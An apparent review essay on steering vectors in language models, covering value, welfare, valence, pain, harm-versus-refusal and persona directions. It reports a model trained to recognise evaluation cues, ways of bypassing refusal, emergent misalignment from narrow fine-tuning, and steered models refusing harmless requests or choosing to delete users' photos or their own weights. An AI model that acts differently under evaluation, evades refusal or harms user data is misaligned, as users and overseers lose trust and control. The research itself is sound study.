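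Scores on ordinary requests also seem to reflect confidence more than liking. Jiang and colleagues scored about 57,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare models. The lowest-scoring prompts included "is Taiwan China?", and the highest-scoring ones asked for a specific fact from a supplied text in a fixed format. The base model showed no such pattern on the same prompts. In a separate test, fine-tuning on questions from a mathematics or science set raised the scores of correct answers to unseen questions from that set, but not to questions from a different mathematics benchmark.

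Almost all of this evidence comes from Qwen3-8B. The rest comes from a 49-billion-parameter Llama-based Nemotron model, for which the researchers extracted a new axis using the same method. From layer 20 onwards, this axis separated tokens before the criterion from tokens after it in new games. The researchers then applied the axis to a copy of the model that others had trained to recognise a fictional company, Wood Labs, as a sign that it was being evaluated. At layer 26, prompts mentioning Wood Labs scored about 0.7 standard deviations higher than deployment prompts, whereas there was almost no difference before that training. These experiments measured scores along the axis and did not test steering, so they are evidence only for readout at a larger scale.

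### The functional welfare axis

Qwen read the guessing games but was not trained on them. In *How's it going?*, Han, Chalmers and Izmailov (2026) trained models by reinforcement learning and examined how the rewards changed them internally. Most rewarded behaviours, such as writing insecure code, already have associations for a model, and these also affect what it learns. To avoid this, the researchers built a maze from emoji with no obvious emotional meaning, such as a ruler, a card index and a receipt.

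At each turn, the model receives its position and the emoji on the four neighbouring squares, and answers N, E, S or W. Moving onto one emoji earns a reward, moving onto another brings a penalty, and each step onto the third brings a small penalty. The researchers call these squares Gold, Mold and Path, but the model's input identifies them only by emoji.

After training, they averaged the model's activations over moves that led to each kind of square. Each vector compares one kind with the other two:

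v_Gold = a_Gold − (a_Mold + a_Path)/2

v_Mold = a_Mold − (a_Gold + a_Path)/2

Williams (2026), in *Do bots feel bad?*, also steered with these vectors on tasks unrelated to the maze. Adding v_Mold made the model's answers to questions about its own state more negative in tone. When solving mathematics problems, the model got stuck in loops, repeatedly interrupting sound reasoning to say it had made a mistake. It also became more likely to refuse requests and less likely to answer "True" when asked whether its own answer was correct. Adding v_Gold had the opposite effects on tone, refusal and stated confidence.

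Han and colleagues interpret the axis as functional welfare, meaning the model's running assessment of whether its goals are being met or frustrated. They call it "functional" because their claim is about behaviour, not experience. *Functional Welfare for AI Safety* (2026) emphasises that confidence, backtracking and refusals of harmless requests all change together. That is evidence for a single underlying variable, but it doesn't show what the variable is. The preference vector also shifted refusals, in a different model.

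### Whether the two vectors are opposite by construction

Han and colleagues report that v_Gold and v_Mold point in almost opposite directions. With only two kinds of square this would be trivial, because Gold minus Mold is always the reverse of Mold minus Gold. Including Path removes that guarantee, but the formulas can still give a negative cosine when Gold and Mold are not opposites in any interesting sense. For example, the cosine is −0.5 if the three averages are equally far apart, like the corners of an equilateral triangle. A cosine near −1 requires all three averages to lie almost on a line.

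One reader asked how to interpret the opposition when each vector is measured partly against the other. Andy Han, the first author, replied that the Path average lies between the other two, though the three averages form more of a triangle than a straight line. He added that the opposition also holds when Path is the only comparison, so that v_Gold is a_Gold − a_Path and v_Mold is a_Mold − a_Path. This is a much better test, because three equally distant averages would give these vectors a cosine of +0.5.

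The strength of the opposition also varies by layer. In *Same Outcome, Different Readout*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) retrained Qwen3-4B with the original code and re-extracted the vectors.

| Qwen3-4B | Lowest cosine at any layer | Mean over layers |
|---|---|---|
| Before maze training | −0.573 | +0.155 |
| After training, Li and colleagues | −0.948 | −0.128 |
| After training, as Han and colleagues report | −0.947 | −0.210 |

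The replication is close, but "nearly antiparallel" describes only the most extreme layer. The result also depends on training details. When Li and colleagues used the settings in the paper's appendix, which differ from the released code in batch size and schedule, the lowest cosine was only −0.694.

A second replication, *functional-wellbeing*, is still in progress by davidafrica, a user of the model-sharing site Hugging Face. Davidafrica warns against relying on the lowest cosine, because the vectors are strongly opposed in early layers just from Gold and Mold being different emoji. That can't explain the match in Li and colleagues' run, where the lowest cosine came at layer 35, at the end of the model. Averaged over late layers, davidafrica found a cosine of −0.54 for Qwen3-4B, barely past the −0.5 that an equilateral triangle would give, and −0.86 for Qwen3-14B, which is clear opposition.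 Llama-3.1-8B, which never mastered the maze, had a cosine of +0.09. Han and colleagues report that their effects hold across model families, but this replication has so far reproduced the opposition only in Qwen.

### Recruited or created

Han and colleagues' main claim is that the maze training uses an axis the model already has. When they extracted vectors in the same way from a model that had never trained on the maze, the vectors did not separate positive from negative emotion concepts as v_Gold and v_Mold did. But adding the maze-trained model's vectors to this model changed its tone, backtracking, confidence and refusal in the same ways as before. The direction must therefore have had these effects already, and the maze training aligned the representations of Gold and Mold moves with it. The effects also appear in models that have only been pretrained.

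Several controls support this account. The effects persist when the researchers swap which emoji earns the reward, so they do not come from the meaning of a particular emoji. They also persist across model sizes and training algorithms, and largely persist when the researchers replace reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example outputs. Learning to reach one emoji and avoid another may therefore be enough without any numerical reward, which makes the finding broader than the paper's title suggests.

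Li and colleagues' experiments suggest that the training does more than connect the maze to an existing direction. They used a smaller maze in which a wind carries the model onto a good square (+15 points) or a bad one (−15), whatever move the model makes. In half the runs, a message announces the outcome a few moves ahead. They took the difference in means between good and bad outcomes, which is related but not identical to Han and colleagues' vectors.

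Before maze training, adding this direction at its natural strength changed 3.8% of Qwen3-4B's moves, while random directions of the same length changed at most 1%. But the model hardly relied on it. A good and a bad announcement led to different moves 31.3% of the time, and removing the direction at one layer lowered this only to 30.3%. In a separate test, removing directions at three layers reduced the difference in move probabilities between the two announcements by about 2% before maze training and by 19% after it.

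The direction also became a better predictor of future reward, with its share of the predictable variation in that reward rising from about 3% to 38%. So a steerable direction existed before training, but its connection to reward and its role in the model's decisions both grew as training went on. This comparison rests on a single training run.

### The same outcome can get different scores

A measure of how well things are going should give the same score to the same outcome, however that outcome is presented. Li and colleagues tested this in four models that had not been trained on the maze. They first changed the wording of the outcome from a number, such as +15, to a sentence saying that the wind had added fifteen points. A direction fitted on the numbers kept at least 87% of its above-chance AUROC on the sentences. Directions fitted on the sentences transferred less well to the numbers,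 and the one in Gemma-3-4B kept only 37%.

The direction generalised less well when the history changed. The researchers fitted it on runs where a message had announced the wind, then applied it to runs with no announcement. Both kinds of run stated the final score change in the same way, but the direction kept only 24–55% of its above-chance AUROC. In Qwen3-4B, AUROC fell from 0.83 to 0.58. When the researchers replayed a run and swapped a good announcement for a bad one, or vice versa, the average gap between good and bad outcomes slightly reversed, even though the rest of the transcript was unchanged. Maze training reduced this dependence on history but did not remove it.

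The result is evidence that the direction does not measure the outcome alone. Li and colleagues note that it fits theories of emotion in which expectation is part of the state, so that an expected loss may produce a different state from a sudden loss of the same amount. Anyone using such a score to monitor a model would need to know what the model had been told earlier.

### Two recipes, similar effects

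Jiang and colleagues consider the functional welfare axis consistent with their own findings, because steering along either direction changes confidence and backtracking. However, the methods used to find the directions differ in ways that may matter.

| | Value axis | Functional welfare axis |
|---|---|---|
| Training before extraction | none | reinforcement learning in a maze |
| Contrast | text after and before the criterion is met | moves onto rewarded, punished and neutral squares |
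| Model for the main analyses | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-4B |
| Effects of a positive push | more stated confidence, less backtracking, terser code | more stated confidence, more positive tone, fewer refusals |
| Possible quirk of the recipe | position in the paragraph | which emoji comes next |

Similar effects do not show that the directions match. The two models do not share a coordinate system, so comparing the directions directly would require building both in one model.

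The directions may also differ in timing. The value axis predicts what Qwen will write about its answer before Qwen writes it. Williams points out that Han and colleagues measured scores on the functional welfare axis for grade-school mathematics problems just after telling the model "That's right" or "That's wrong". A high score there could reflect the positive feedback rather than a prediction. He also notes that they extracted the vectors at the move that reaches a square, when the outcome is already settled.

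Williams mainly objects to treating such an axis as evidence of valence. People often feel anxious as they get close to a goal, and a calm chess player can follow the state of the game without much pleasure or displeasure. He adds that Han and colleagues found no separate score for each available move, which a model would need to compare its options along the axis. The backtracking results might reflect a simpler choice between persisting and switching, but he thinks this needs more evidence. He considers the preference vector the strongest evidence so far for a scale on which a model compares options.

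The maze experiments also leave open whether the trained models came to like the rewarded emoji. When a reader asked whether the models saw themselves as seeking Gold, Han said some of the questions in the steering tests had been designed with this in mind. The results were unclear, and he left the analysis out of the paper. He thinks the models probably don't see themselves this way outside the maze, though his team did not study this rigorously.

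Neither axis is a proven way to change what a model aims for. Steering in the positive direction makes the model more confident in its current course, whether or not that course is good, and may make it less likely to correct its mistakes.

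## Directions learned from pleasant and unpleasant text

The maze and the guessing games tie a direction to success at a task. Researchers can look for valence more directly by collecting texts that describe pleasant and unpleasant states and taking the difference between the model's mean activations on the two sets. It is hard to test whether the resulting vector represents valence, because a vector built from cheerful and gloomy writing will probably make the model's own writing more cheerful or gloomy, which is little evidence about what the model prefers.

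### Steering the tone of text

*Negative Before Positive* (2026) tested steering of tone in three small Llama and Qwen models. Adding a direction for good news moved neutral prompts towards positive valence, and subtracting it moved 70–84% of them towards negative valence. Steering can also make text less coherent, and the effect varies by emotion. In *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (2026), text steered towards joy scored 8.45 out of 10 for coherence, while text steered towards anger scored 2.43, perhaps because the model encodes emotions along a curve and steering in a straight line moves off it.

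Other vectors target the judgements behind an emotion. According to appraisal theory in psychology, what people feel depends on how they evaluate a situation, such as whether it is pleasant and who caused it. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Emotion Inference in Large Language Models*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2025) used 6,800 short accounts of emotional events, whose writers had named the emotion they felt and rated the event on 23 appraisals. They trained a linear probe for each appraisal, then removed the part of each probe's vector that overlapped with the other vectors.

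In Llama 3.2 1B, adding the pleasantness vector at layer 9 of 16 made the model attribute joy and pride to the writers more often. Subtracting it made the model attribute sadness, guilt and anger more often. Adding the vector for someone else's responsibility increased attributions of anger, and subtracting it increased attributions of guilt. At early layers the changes did not fit the theory, and at late layers steering had no effect.

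Tak and colleagues trained emotion probes in ten models but steered appraisals in only one of them. Their task also concerns other people's feelings. A model can infer that a writer felt guilty without itself evaluating anything as bad, so these vectors may be descriptive rather than evaluative.

### Two zones with no meaning of their own

Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), cited in Berg and Kaiser's *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence* (2026), identified representations of emotion concepts in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 that predict and causally influence the model's preferences and other behaviour. Berg and Kaiser ask whether a positive or negative state can affect a later choice when nothing in the text reveals it.

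They built their valence vector from short first-person passages written by Claude Sonnet 4.6. There were 224 passages about positive states (contentment, absorption in a task, relief and serenity) and 224 about negative ones (distress, frustration, weariness and dread). They averaged each model's activations over the tokens of each passage, at the middle layer, and took the difference in means, Δ. They then removed the ten directions, u₁ to u₁₀, along which activations on 96 neutral passages varied most:

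v = Δ − Σⱼ (Δ·uⱼ)uⱼ

This step removes variation that is common in any text, such as differences in topic or style.

The full steering strength for each model was the largest at which it still wrote coherently and its text shifted detectably in valence. This was 30% of the typical activation norm in OLMo-2-32B and the three Qwen models, 15% in Gemma-3-27B, 60% in Llama-3.1-8B and 70% in Mistral-Small-24B. These strengths are large compared with the 6% that Gilg and colleagues used to steer choices between tasks.

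In each session, the model "visits" two zones with arbitrary names, such as Zone K7 and Zone M2, six times each. On every visit it writes a few sentences about its experience there. The researchers steer the model during visits to one randomly chosen zone and leave it alone during visits to the other. They then switch steering off and ask in which zone the model would like to continue. They measure the choice by a margin,

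m = log p(steered zone) − log p(unsteered zone)

where p is the probability that the model gives to each name. A positive margin favours the steered zone.

Positive steering made the model describe the zone more pleasantly and choose it more often. However, the descriptions were still in the conversation when the model chose, so it could have been responding to its own words.

### Separating the words from the stored computation

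To rule this out, Berg and Kaiser used the transformer's KV cache. At each layer, the model computes two vectors for every token: a key, which helps determine how much later tokens draw on that token, and a value, which is the information they receive from it. ("Value" is only a technical name here.) The model stores both in the cache to avoid recomputing them for each new token. If researchers steer a model while it processes a passage, the altered keys and values stay in the cache after steering stops.

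Berg and Kaiser therefore ran each finished conversation through the model again without steering, which gave a clean cache for the same words. The margin with the clean cache measures the text channel, meaning the effect of the words alone. The hidden-state channel is whatever the original cache adds:

hidden-state effect = m(original cache) − m(clean cache)

They also ran a stricter version in which the model wrote all its descriptions without steering. They then steered it only while it reprocessed the passages about one zone. The words were the same at every steering strength, so differences in wording could not explain the effect.

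In one such session with OLMo-2-32B, the margin was 1.78 with the clean cache and 3.53 after full positive steering. The odds in favour of the steered zone rose from about 6 to 1 to about 34 to 1. The model chose that zone in both cases, so a large shift in the margin does not always change the answer.

### Results in seven models

In OLMo-2-32B, the model that Berg and Kaiser studied most closely, preference for the steered zone increased in both channels as steering became more positive. With fixed text, the hidden-state effect appeared clearly in five of the seven models: OLMo-2-32B, Qwen2.5-32B, Qwen3-14B, Mistral-Small-24B and Llama-3.1-8B. It did not appear in Qwen3-32B or Gemma-3-27B. When the models wrote their descriptions under steering, the pattern held in four.

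The result depends partly on the question. Berg and Kaiser also asked which zone the model would rather avoid, and the effect reversed in each of the five models, as it should if steering changes how good a zone seems. They then combined the two questions:

combined margin = (m for "continue" − m for "avoid") / 2

If steering of any kind made a model less likely to name the steered zone, it would lower both margins equally, and the subtraction would cancel this effect. On the combined measure, the valence vector had a larger effect than the strongest of 24 random directions in all seven models. If it were no different from a random direction, the chance of this in any one model would be 1 in 25. But the effect in Qwen3-32B came entirely from the "avoid" question, and in Gemma it shrank at the highest strengths.

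Gemma tended to disfavour any zone where Berg and Kaiser had steered it, whatever the direction of steering. The choice of layer may also have contributed, because they steered at layer 31 of 62, later than the layers where the preference vector worked best.

Random directions are a weak control, so Berg and Kaiser also built vectors for indoor versus outdoor, large versus small, and fast versus slow. In the five models with a clear effect, these vectors moved the choice less than the valence vector did at the same length. Some shifted the margin the same way whether added or subtracted, which suggests a general aversion to being steered rather than a response to the concept.

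Steering might also have changed the model's memory of each zone. When Berg and Kaiser asked the models to reproduce a passage word for word, accuracy stayed broadly stable in five models but fell at high steering strengths in Gemma and Mistral, so poorer recall could explain part of the effect in Mistral.

Even without descriptions, when each visit consisted of only the zone's name and an empty reply, the valence vector outperformed all 24 random directions in every model except Gemma. Small pushes were also enough in OLMo-2-32B, Qwen3-14B and Llama-3.1-8B, where six visits at one thirty-second of full strength left a detectable effect. For OLMo, a push of that strength is about 1% of the typical activation norm.

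The same method seems to work through different mechanisms in different models. Berg and Kaiser combined steered attention keys with clean values, and clean keys with steered values, in three models. The keys accounted for most of the effect in Llama-3.1-8B, the values accounted for most of it in Qwen3-14B, and both contributed in OLMo.

### Whether the state belongs to the model or to the zone

If a model's choices depended on its own states, steering it during its own visits should affect its choice more than steering it during someone else's. Berg and Kaiser rewrote the fixed descriptions so that a person called Maya visited the zones, then steered the model while it read about her visits. On the combined measure, this moved the model's own choice about as much as steering during its own visits had. The ratios of the two effects were 1.08 in OLMo-2-32B, 1.01 in Qwen2.5-32B and 0.99 in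 Llama-3.1-8B. Other wordings of the question gave ratios from 0.64 to 1.22, and steering during the model's own visits did not consistently have the larger effect in any model.

When the model and Maya visited the zones in the same conversation, steering the model's own visits affected its choice slightly more than steering Maya's visits did. Steering Maya's visits had 88% as much effect in OLMo and 80% as much in Qwen2.5. The model's prediction of Maya's choice depended more on her visits. But steering also shifted its prediction for Sam, a third person who had visited neither zone, at least as much as it shifted the model's own choice.

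Sam has no basis for a preference. Berg and Kaiser conclude that the model mainly treats the induced state as a property of the zone, which it expects anyone to take into account. This fits a direction that marks things as good or bad, and is weak evidence that the model remembers how it felt. The experiments did not include a persona with different tastes, so they don't establish whose standards the direction reflects. Choices between tasks that a model already likes or dislikes would be a harder test than choices between meaningless labels.

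### The link to choice forms late in training

Berg and Kaiser looked for the point in training at which valence begins to affect choice, using versions of OLMo-2-32B that its developers had released from successive stages. They compared the base model with the versions after supervised fine-tuning, direct preference optimisation, and a final round of reinforcement learning. They gave all four versions the same conversations and used the same vector, taken from the final model.

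The hidden-state effect was nearly absent in the base model and still small after supervised fine-tuning. It grew to about its final size during preference optimisation, then fell slightly in the last stage.

Berg and Kaiser extracted the vector separately from each version of the model, and the base model's vector was almost identical in direction to the final model's (cosine 0.995). Steering each version with its own vector gave essentially the same results, so the weak effect in the base model can't come from steering it in the wrong direction. Training can greatly change how much a steering vector affects behaviour while leaving its direction nearly the same.

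Berg and Kaiser suggest that preference optimisation connects an existing representation of valence to choice, much as Han and colleagues argue that maze training draws on an existing welfare axis. Preference optimisation may also have had a less specific effect, which was to make the model choose more decisively, whatever the reason for its choice. The influence of written descriptions grew over the same stages, and even pleasant descriptions that the base model could read barely affected its choices. The comparison covers only one family of checkpoints.

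### Removing an unpleasant state

In another experiment, Berg and Kaiser gave OLMo-2-32B control over its own steering. They told the model that they were applying an "adjustment" to its processing, without saying what it did, and let it write two replies under steering. They then gave it one tool that applied the adjustment and another that cleared it from the next reply.

The model cleared the adjustment on about 35% of turns at full negative strength and about 21% at half strength, compared with 4–5% for positive steering and about 7% for random directions. It sometimes denied having any experiences in the same reply in which it used the tool.

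The model did not seek out positive steering to the same extent. After full positive steering, it applied the adjustment at the first opportunity in 13.5% of conversations, compared with 10% without steering. This difference could easily be due to chance.

This test does not separate the hidden state from the words the model wrote under steering. People also tend to reset things that are going wrong, so a negative vector might make the model more likely to call a tool with "reset" in its name simply by association. In a related experiment, a vector for pain did not have this effect, which suggests that association can't fully explain the result.

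### A direction for pain

Tagliabue, Dung and Berg (2026), in *The Pain Axis*, looked for a direction specific to pain in 25 open models of 2 to 72 billion parameters, drawn from five families. They defined pain broadly, to include grief, humiliation, acting against one's values and repeated failure. They took the average activation on sentences about such situations and subtracted the average on control sentences about fear, other negative emotions, bad events, harmless bodily sensations and neutral facts. They then removed the main directions of variation among the controls.

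The method worked as a readout in every model. On natural-language sentences, AUROC was between 0.93 and 1.00, and base models did about as well as instruction-tuned ones.

The pain direction's similarity to directions for other negative states depends on the baseline used to build them. Its average cosine was only 0.12 with fear and 0.21 with negative emotion, but both were among the controls, so the subtraction had already removed much of what they share with pain. When Tagliabue and colleagues built every direction against neutral sentences instead, the cosines rose to 0.58 and 0.77.

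Scores on the direction also depended on who was being harmed. The researchers scored 420 short conversations in standard deviations from each model's average. Conversations in which a user insulted, threatened or gaslighted the model scored 0.43 on average, and those in which the user was suffering scored −0.60. Abuse of the model scored higher than user suffering in all 25 models, while directions for fear and negative emotion showed the opposite pattern. Rewriting insults so that users aimed them at themselves lowered the score, although the wording hardly changed.

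That differs from Berg and Kaiser's result, where it made little difference who had visited a zone. However, Tagliabue and colleagues read the activations just before the model's reply, so their score might track the pain of whoever is about to speak rather than the model's own.

Adding the pain vector to neutral prompts that ended in "I feel:" had a similar effect in all 25 models. As the vector's strength increased, the generated text moved from vague discomfort to worthlessness and failure, and then to repetition or nonsense. The strength at which each stage appeared varied between models.

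An earlier version of the paper claimed in its title that models act to relieve this pain, but the revised version reports no evidence that they do. Using the same reset tool, Tagliabue and colleagues found that OLMo-2-32B cleared the pain vector on 2–5% of turns and random vectors on 7–9%. So two vectors for unpleasant states, built by similar methods, had different effects on how the same model used the same tool.

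### Pain steering and harmful choices

The pain vector did change other choices. Tagliabue and colleagues gave Qwen2.5 models two buttons with stated consequences and required them to press one. They had first fine-tuned the models to stop giving stock denials of having feelings, so the rates may not hold for the released versions. These are the shares of first choices in which the 32-billion-parameter model picked the harmful button:

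| Harmful button and its alternative | No steering | Random | Fear | Sadness | Pain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the user's photos, or do nothing | 0% | 13% | 3% | 59% | 75% |
| Delete the user's photos, or turn on a lamp | 0% | 8% | 7% | 10% | 83% |
| Delete the user's photos, or delete their spam | 0% | 19% | 16% | 61% | 94% |
| Delete the model's own weights, or turn on a lamp | 1% | 15% | 15% | 36% | 88% |

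None of these buttons offered relief, so relief does not explain the model's choices. When the button that deleted photos also came with a promise to relieve the model's pain, the steered model chose it 55% of the time, down from 75%. General damage to the model is also an unlikely explanation, since it answered factual questions as accurately as before steering.

The vector seems to draw the model towards naming the harmful button whatever the question, rather than making it prefer harm. In another test, Tagliabue and colleagues asked which button would be better to press and which would be worse, and on 52% of prompts the steered model named the harmful button in answer to both. The valence vector passed a similar test in five models, because its effect reversed when the question changed from "continue" to "avoid".

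The effect also depends on steering within a narrow range of strengths. At half the chosen strength, most choices were close to the unsteered model's. At one and a half times that strength, choices depended heavily on which button was listed first. Without steering, the model never chose to delete the photos in 560 trials that followed insulting or dismissive conversations, even though such conversations raise the score on the pain direction. Strong steering can therefore produce behaviour that ordinary activity along the same direction does not.

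### When "good" and "true" share a direction

A vector that makes a model judge things more favourably may also make it more likely to agree that they are true. Lu, Song and Wang (2025), in *A Unified Representation Underlying the Judgment of Large Language Models*, asked Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct to support or oppose statements on social questions, such as whether abortion should be legal. They took the first principal component of the activations just before the answer, the direction along which those activations vary most. Scores on this component correlated with the model's answers at 0.89.

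Steering along this direction also made the model rate news headlines as more positive or more negative, and choose "correct" over "incorrect" when the context gave no reason to pick either. It had no significant effect on choices between neutral words, such as "apple" and "banana".

Lu and colleagues then had the model judge simple claims about alphabetical order and derived a separate direction from its activations. Scores on the two directions correlated at 0.995. They call the shared dimension the Valence-Assent Axis, where assent means accepting a claim as true.

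The correlation overstates how similar the directions are, as the vectors had a similarity of only 0.64. Across eight models, the similarity was 0.38–0.80 for truth and 0.33–0.68 for a direction derived from pleasant and unpleasant words. If activations form two well-separated groups, such as those before "right" and those before "wrong", many different directions will separate them and give highly correlated scores. The evidence better supports the view that the directions share a component than the view that they are a single axis.

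In seven of the eight models, scores on the axis predicted the model's own answers better than they predicted the correct answers. In Gemma-2-9B, the AUROC was 1.00 for the model's answers and 0.71 for the correct ones. The axis therefore mostly tracks what the model is about to endorse rather than what is true.

This complicates claims to have steered a model's values. If an added vector makes a model rate a policy more highly, the model may now evaluate the policy as better, or it may simply be more inclined to endorse whatever the prompt puts forward. True but unwelcome claims could separate these explanations. If a user says that an operation has failed and asks the model to confirm it from the medical notes, a push towards assent should make the model agree, while a push towards "good" should make it more reluctant. Berg and Kaiser's "avoid" question partly controls for a bias towards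 assent, since a general tendency to endorse the steered zone would make the model favour that zone under both questions.

Because of this overlap, trying to make a model value something more could also distort what it says about the facts. When Lu and colleagues steered against the correct answer, models often invented reasons to support the wrong one. Qwen2.5-14B, for example, defended the claim that "ice" comes before "house" alphabetically by writing that "i" comes before "h". On factual questions, stronger steering against the truth made such coherent but false arguments more likely in all eight models.

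## Directions for harm and for harmful character

A language model may refuse to explain how to make a bomb because it represents the request as harmful, or only because it has learned to refuse requests of that kind. Researchers often treated the direction that controls refusal as a direction for harm too, because harmful requests score high on it. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) argue that models represent harmfulness and refusal separately. If so, a steering vector could change whether a model refuses a request without changing whether it represents the request as harmful.

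### Judging harm and refusing

Most requests can't be used to separate harm from refusal, because models usually refuse harmful requests and accept harmless ones. Zhao and colleagues therefore studied harmful requests that a model accepted and harmless ones that it refused. They recorded activations in chat versions of Qwen2, Llama 2 and Llama 3 at the last token of the request and at the last token of the whole prompt, which comes after a few template tokens that close the user's turn.

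At the end of the request, the activations grouped requests by whether they were harmful. A few tokens later, at the end of the prompt, they grouped them by whether the model was about to accept or refuse. Harmful requests that the model accepted therefore lay closer to other harmful requests at the first position and closer to other accepted requests at the second. Harmless requests that the model refused moved from the harmless group to the refused group.

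The harmfulness direction is the difference between the mean activations for harmful and harmless requests at the first position. Its cosine similarity with the refusal direction is only about 0.1 in Llama 2. Adding either direction makes a model refuse harmless requests, so refusal rates cannot distinguish them. Zhao and colleagues therefore asked the model whether a request could cause harm, and to answer "Certainly" for yes or "No" for no. For a harmless request, adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction left it at "No".

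The order of processing could explain this. If the model first detects harm and then uses that result to determine whether it refuses, steering the harm signal will change both the judgement of harm and the refusal, while steering refusal will change only the refusal.

The refusal half of the test is weaker than it looks, however. A reader of Zhao and colleagues' forum post pointed out that "No" answers the question rather than refusing to answer it. Zhao and colleagues replied that the refusal direction mostly elicits words with a refusing meaning. If so, it would favour "No" whatever the model had judged. Their slides fit this reading, because adding the refusal direction to a request about making a bomb also produced "No", which is the wrong answer. Swapping the answer words, as Gao and colleagues did with their letters, would better test whether the judgement stays the same.

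Other results support the separation between harm and refusal without depending on the word "No". Zhao and colleagues found that some ways of bypassing refusal, including malicious fine-tuning, leave the harm signal largely intact. The signal can therefore help detect unsafe requests that a model would accept. *HARC* (2026) proposes a different defence, fine-tuning models to couple the two directions.

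The separation is less clear in some models. In *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) removed the refusal direction and tested the models' moral judgements. Accuracy changed by about two percentage points in OLMo-3-7B but fell from 75% to 60% in Llama-3.1-8B, where removing random directions had almost no effect. When he repeated the question about harm, adding a harm direction reversed 33% of answers in Qwen2.5-14B and 23% in Llama-3.1-8B. In a second test on Llama, which included random directions of equal length as a control, the harm direction reversed no answers and pushed them slightly towards "safe". The evidence that a harm direction controls judgements of harm is therefore stronger for Qwen than for Llama.

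Harm also differs from moral wrongness. Reblitz-Richardson built a small set of moral directions by comparing moral and neutral texts, and estimates that about 85% of the harm direction lies outside them. In OLMo, he swapped only the moral part of the activations between matched requests. This reproduced 66% of a full swap's effect on moral judgement but only 24% of its effect on refusal, though with 42 pairs the difference between the two isn't statistically secure. In Llama, the corresponding figures were 79% and 85%. A vector that changes a model's moral judgements could therefore have little effect on refusals in one model and a large effect in another.

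### Different harms and different languages

Different kinds of harm, such as fraud, violence and self-harm, may not share a single direction. Zhao and colleagues report that harmfulness directions vary between categories of risk, while refusal directions are more consistent. *HarmThoughts* (2026) compared vectors for several kinds of harmful behaviour in models' written reasoning and found distinct directions in four models.

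Even a single category may involve several directions. *The Geometry of Harmfulness in LLMs through Subconcept Probing* (2025) describes probes for subcategories of harm in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2-7B. The researchers removed each probe's direction from the activations and trained new probes, which were still highly accurate. The researchers suggest that the representation may be nonlinear, but a linear representation with several directions would give the same result. The new probes might also have learned facts about topics, as happened when Gilg and colleagues repeatedly removed preference directions from Gemma.

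Probes that were accurate within a category did not necessarily work on a new dataset. The combined probes, applied to the residual stream, usually classified ordinary mathematics problems correctly as harmless but did poorly on HarmBench, a separate collection of harmful requests. Such probes may therefore miss kinds of harm that differ from those they were trained on.

The results on transfer between languages concern refusal rather than the judgement of harm. *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (2025) reports broad transfer, but *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (2026) found that directions from Bashkir and Tajik, where safety training had worked poorly, had no measurable effect in any language tested. Because a model's refusals do not always match its judgements of harm, neither result establishes whether a harmfulness direction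 from one language works in another.

### Persona vectors

A model can recognise harm without being inclined to cause it. To control the inclination, Chen, Arditi and colleagues (2025) introduced persona vectors, which are directions for character traits such as "evil", sycophancy and a tendency to hallucinate. The method starts from a plain-language description of the trait. A model answers the same kinds of question under instructions to either show or avoid the trait, and a judge model discards answers that do not match the instructions. The persona vector is the difference between the two groups' mean activations over the tokens of the remaining answers.

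A persona vector, such as the one for "evil", is meant to move any character towards one trait, whether or not that character considers the trait good. The preference vector, by contrast, made an evil persona more evil but did not make the default assistant evil.

Persona vectors can carry over between stages of training. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) extracted them from successive versions of OLMo-3-7B. Base models do not reliably follow instructions to adopt a character, so they described someone called Alex and had the model continue the story. Usable vectors appeared within the first 0.22% of pretraining. The earliest had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with the vectors from the end of pretraining. Vectors from early in pretraining still steered the post-trained model, though later ones had stronger effects. Repeating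 the extraction on Apertus-8B, a multilingual model, gave similar results.

Preference optimisation reduced the effect of the "evil" vector in OLMo-3, but increased the effect of valence on choice in Berg and Kaiser's study of OLMo-2. This kind of training can therefore weaken the influence of one evaluative or character-related direction and strengthen that of another.

Persona vectors can also help monitor fine-tuning. If fine-tuning moves a model's activations along the "evil" vector, the model's character may have changed, and training examples that score high on the vector are candidates for removal. But a direction that detects a trait may not predict how strongly the fine-tuned model will show it on a given prompt.

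Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) looked for such a predictor in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*. They fine-tuned models on narrowly harmful data and measured how evil the answers to other prompts became. After fine-tuning, answers were more evil for prompts whose activations in the original model were closer to the average activation of the training data. The correlation between this distance and how evil the answers were averaged −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. This figure uses the best layer for each combination and averages over groups of up to 20 prompts, so predictions for single prompts would be less accurate.

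Distance did not predict the effect of paraphrasing a prompt or adding random tokens to it. A misalignment direction taken from the fine-tuned model's own answers predicted the effect unevenly, with correlations from −0.06 to 0.69. A direction fitted to the measured amount of evil predicted it better, with correlations from 0.33 to 0.75.

### Adding the vector during training

Persona vectors can also limit what a model learns from harmful data. Chen and colleagues added the "evil" vector during fine-tuning and removed it afterwards, a method called preventative steering. Because the added vector already supplies the trait, training is less likely to build it into the model's weights. A more obvious alternative is to subtract the vector, either during fine-tuning or while the finished model is running.

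In *Shifting the Gradient*, Grant, Gillioz and colleagues (2026) tested preventative steering on Qwen2.5-7B. They fine-tuned the model on evil answers written entirely in capital letters, to check whether it would still learn a harmless habit from the same data. Without steering, the model scored 91.9 out of 100 for evil and wrote 99.4% of its letters in capitals. With steering, the evil score was 37.5, but capitals also fell to 50.8%. Stronger steering blocked nearly all of the evil and the capitals too.

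The direction of the vector matters. In a related experiment, random and sycophancy vectors of the same length left at least 95% of the evil in place. Grant and colleagues found that ordinary training on evil data pushed activations further along the "evil" vector, while adding the vector reversed the push. Removing this part of the training signal weakened the protection but did not eliminate it, so the reversal explains only part of the protection.

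Subtracting the vector during training could strengthen the trait, because the model would have to learn more of it to compensate. According to Nadaf's *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), Drake and Eberstadt (2026) found that subtraction raised broad misalignment from 24% to 51% in a 7-billion-parameter model. They ran each condition only once.

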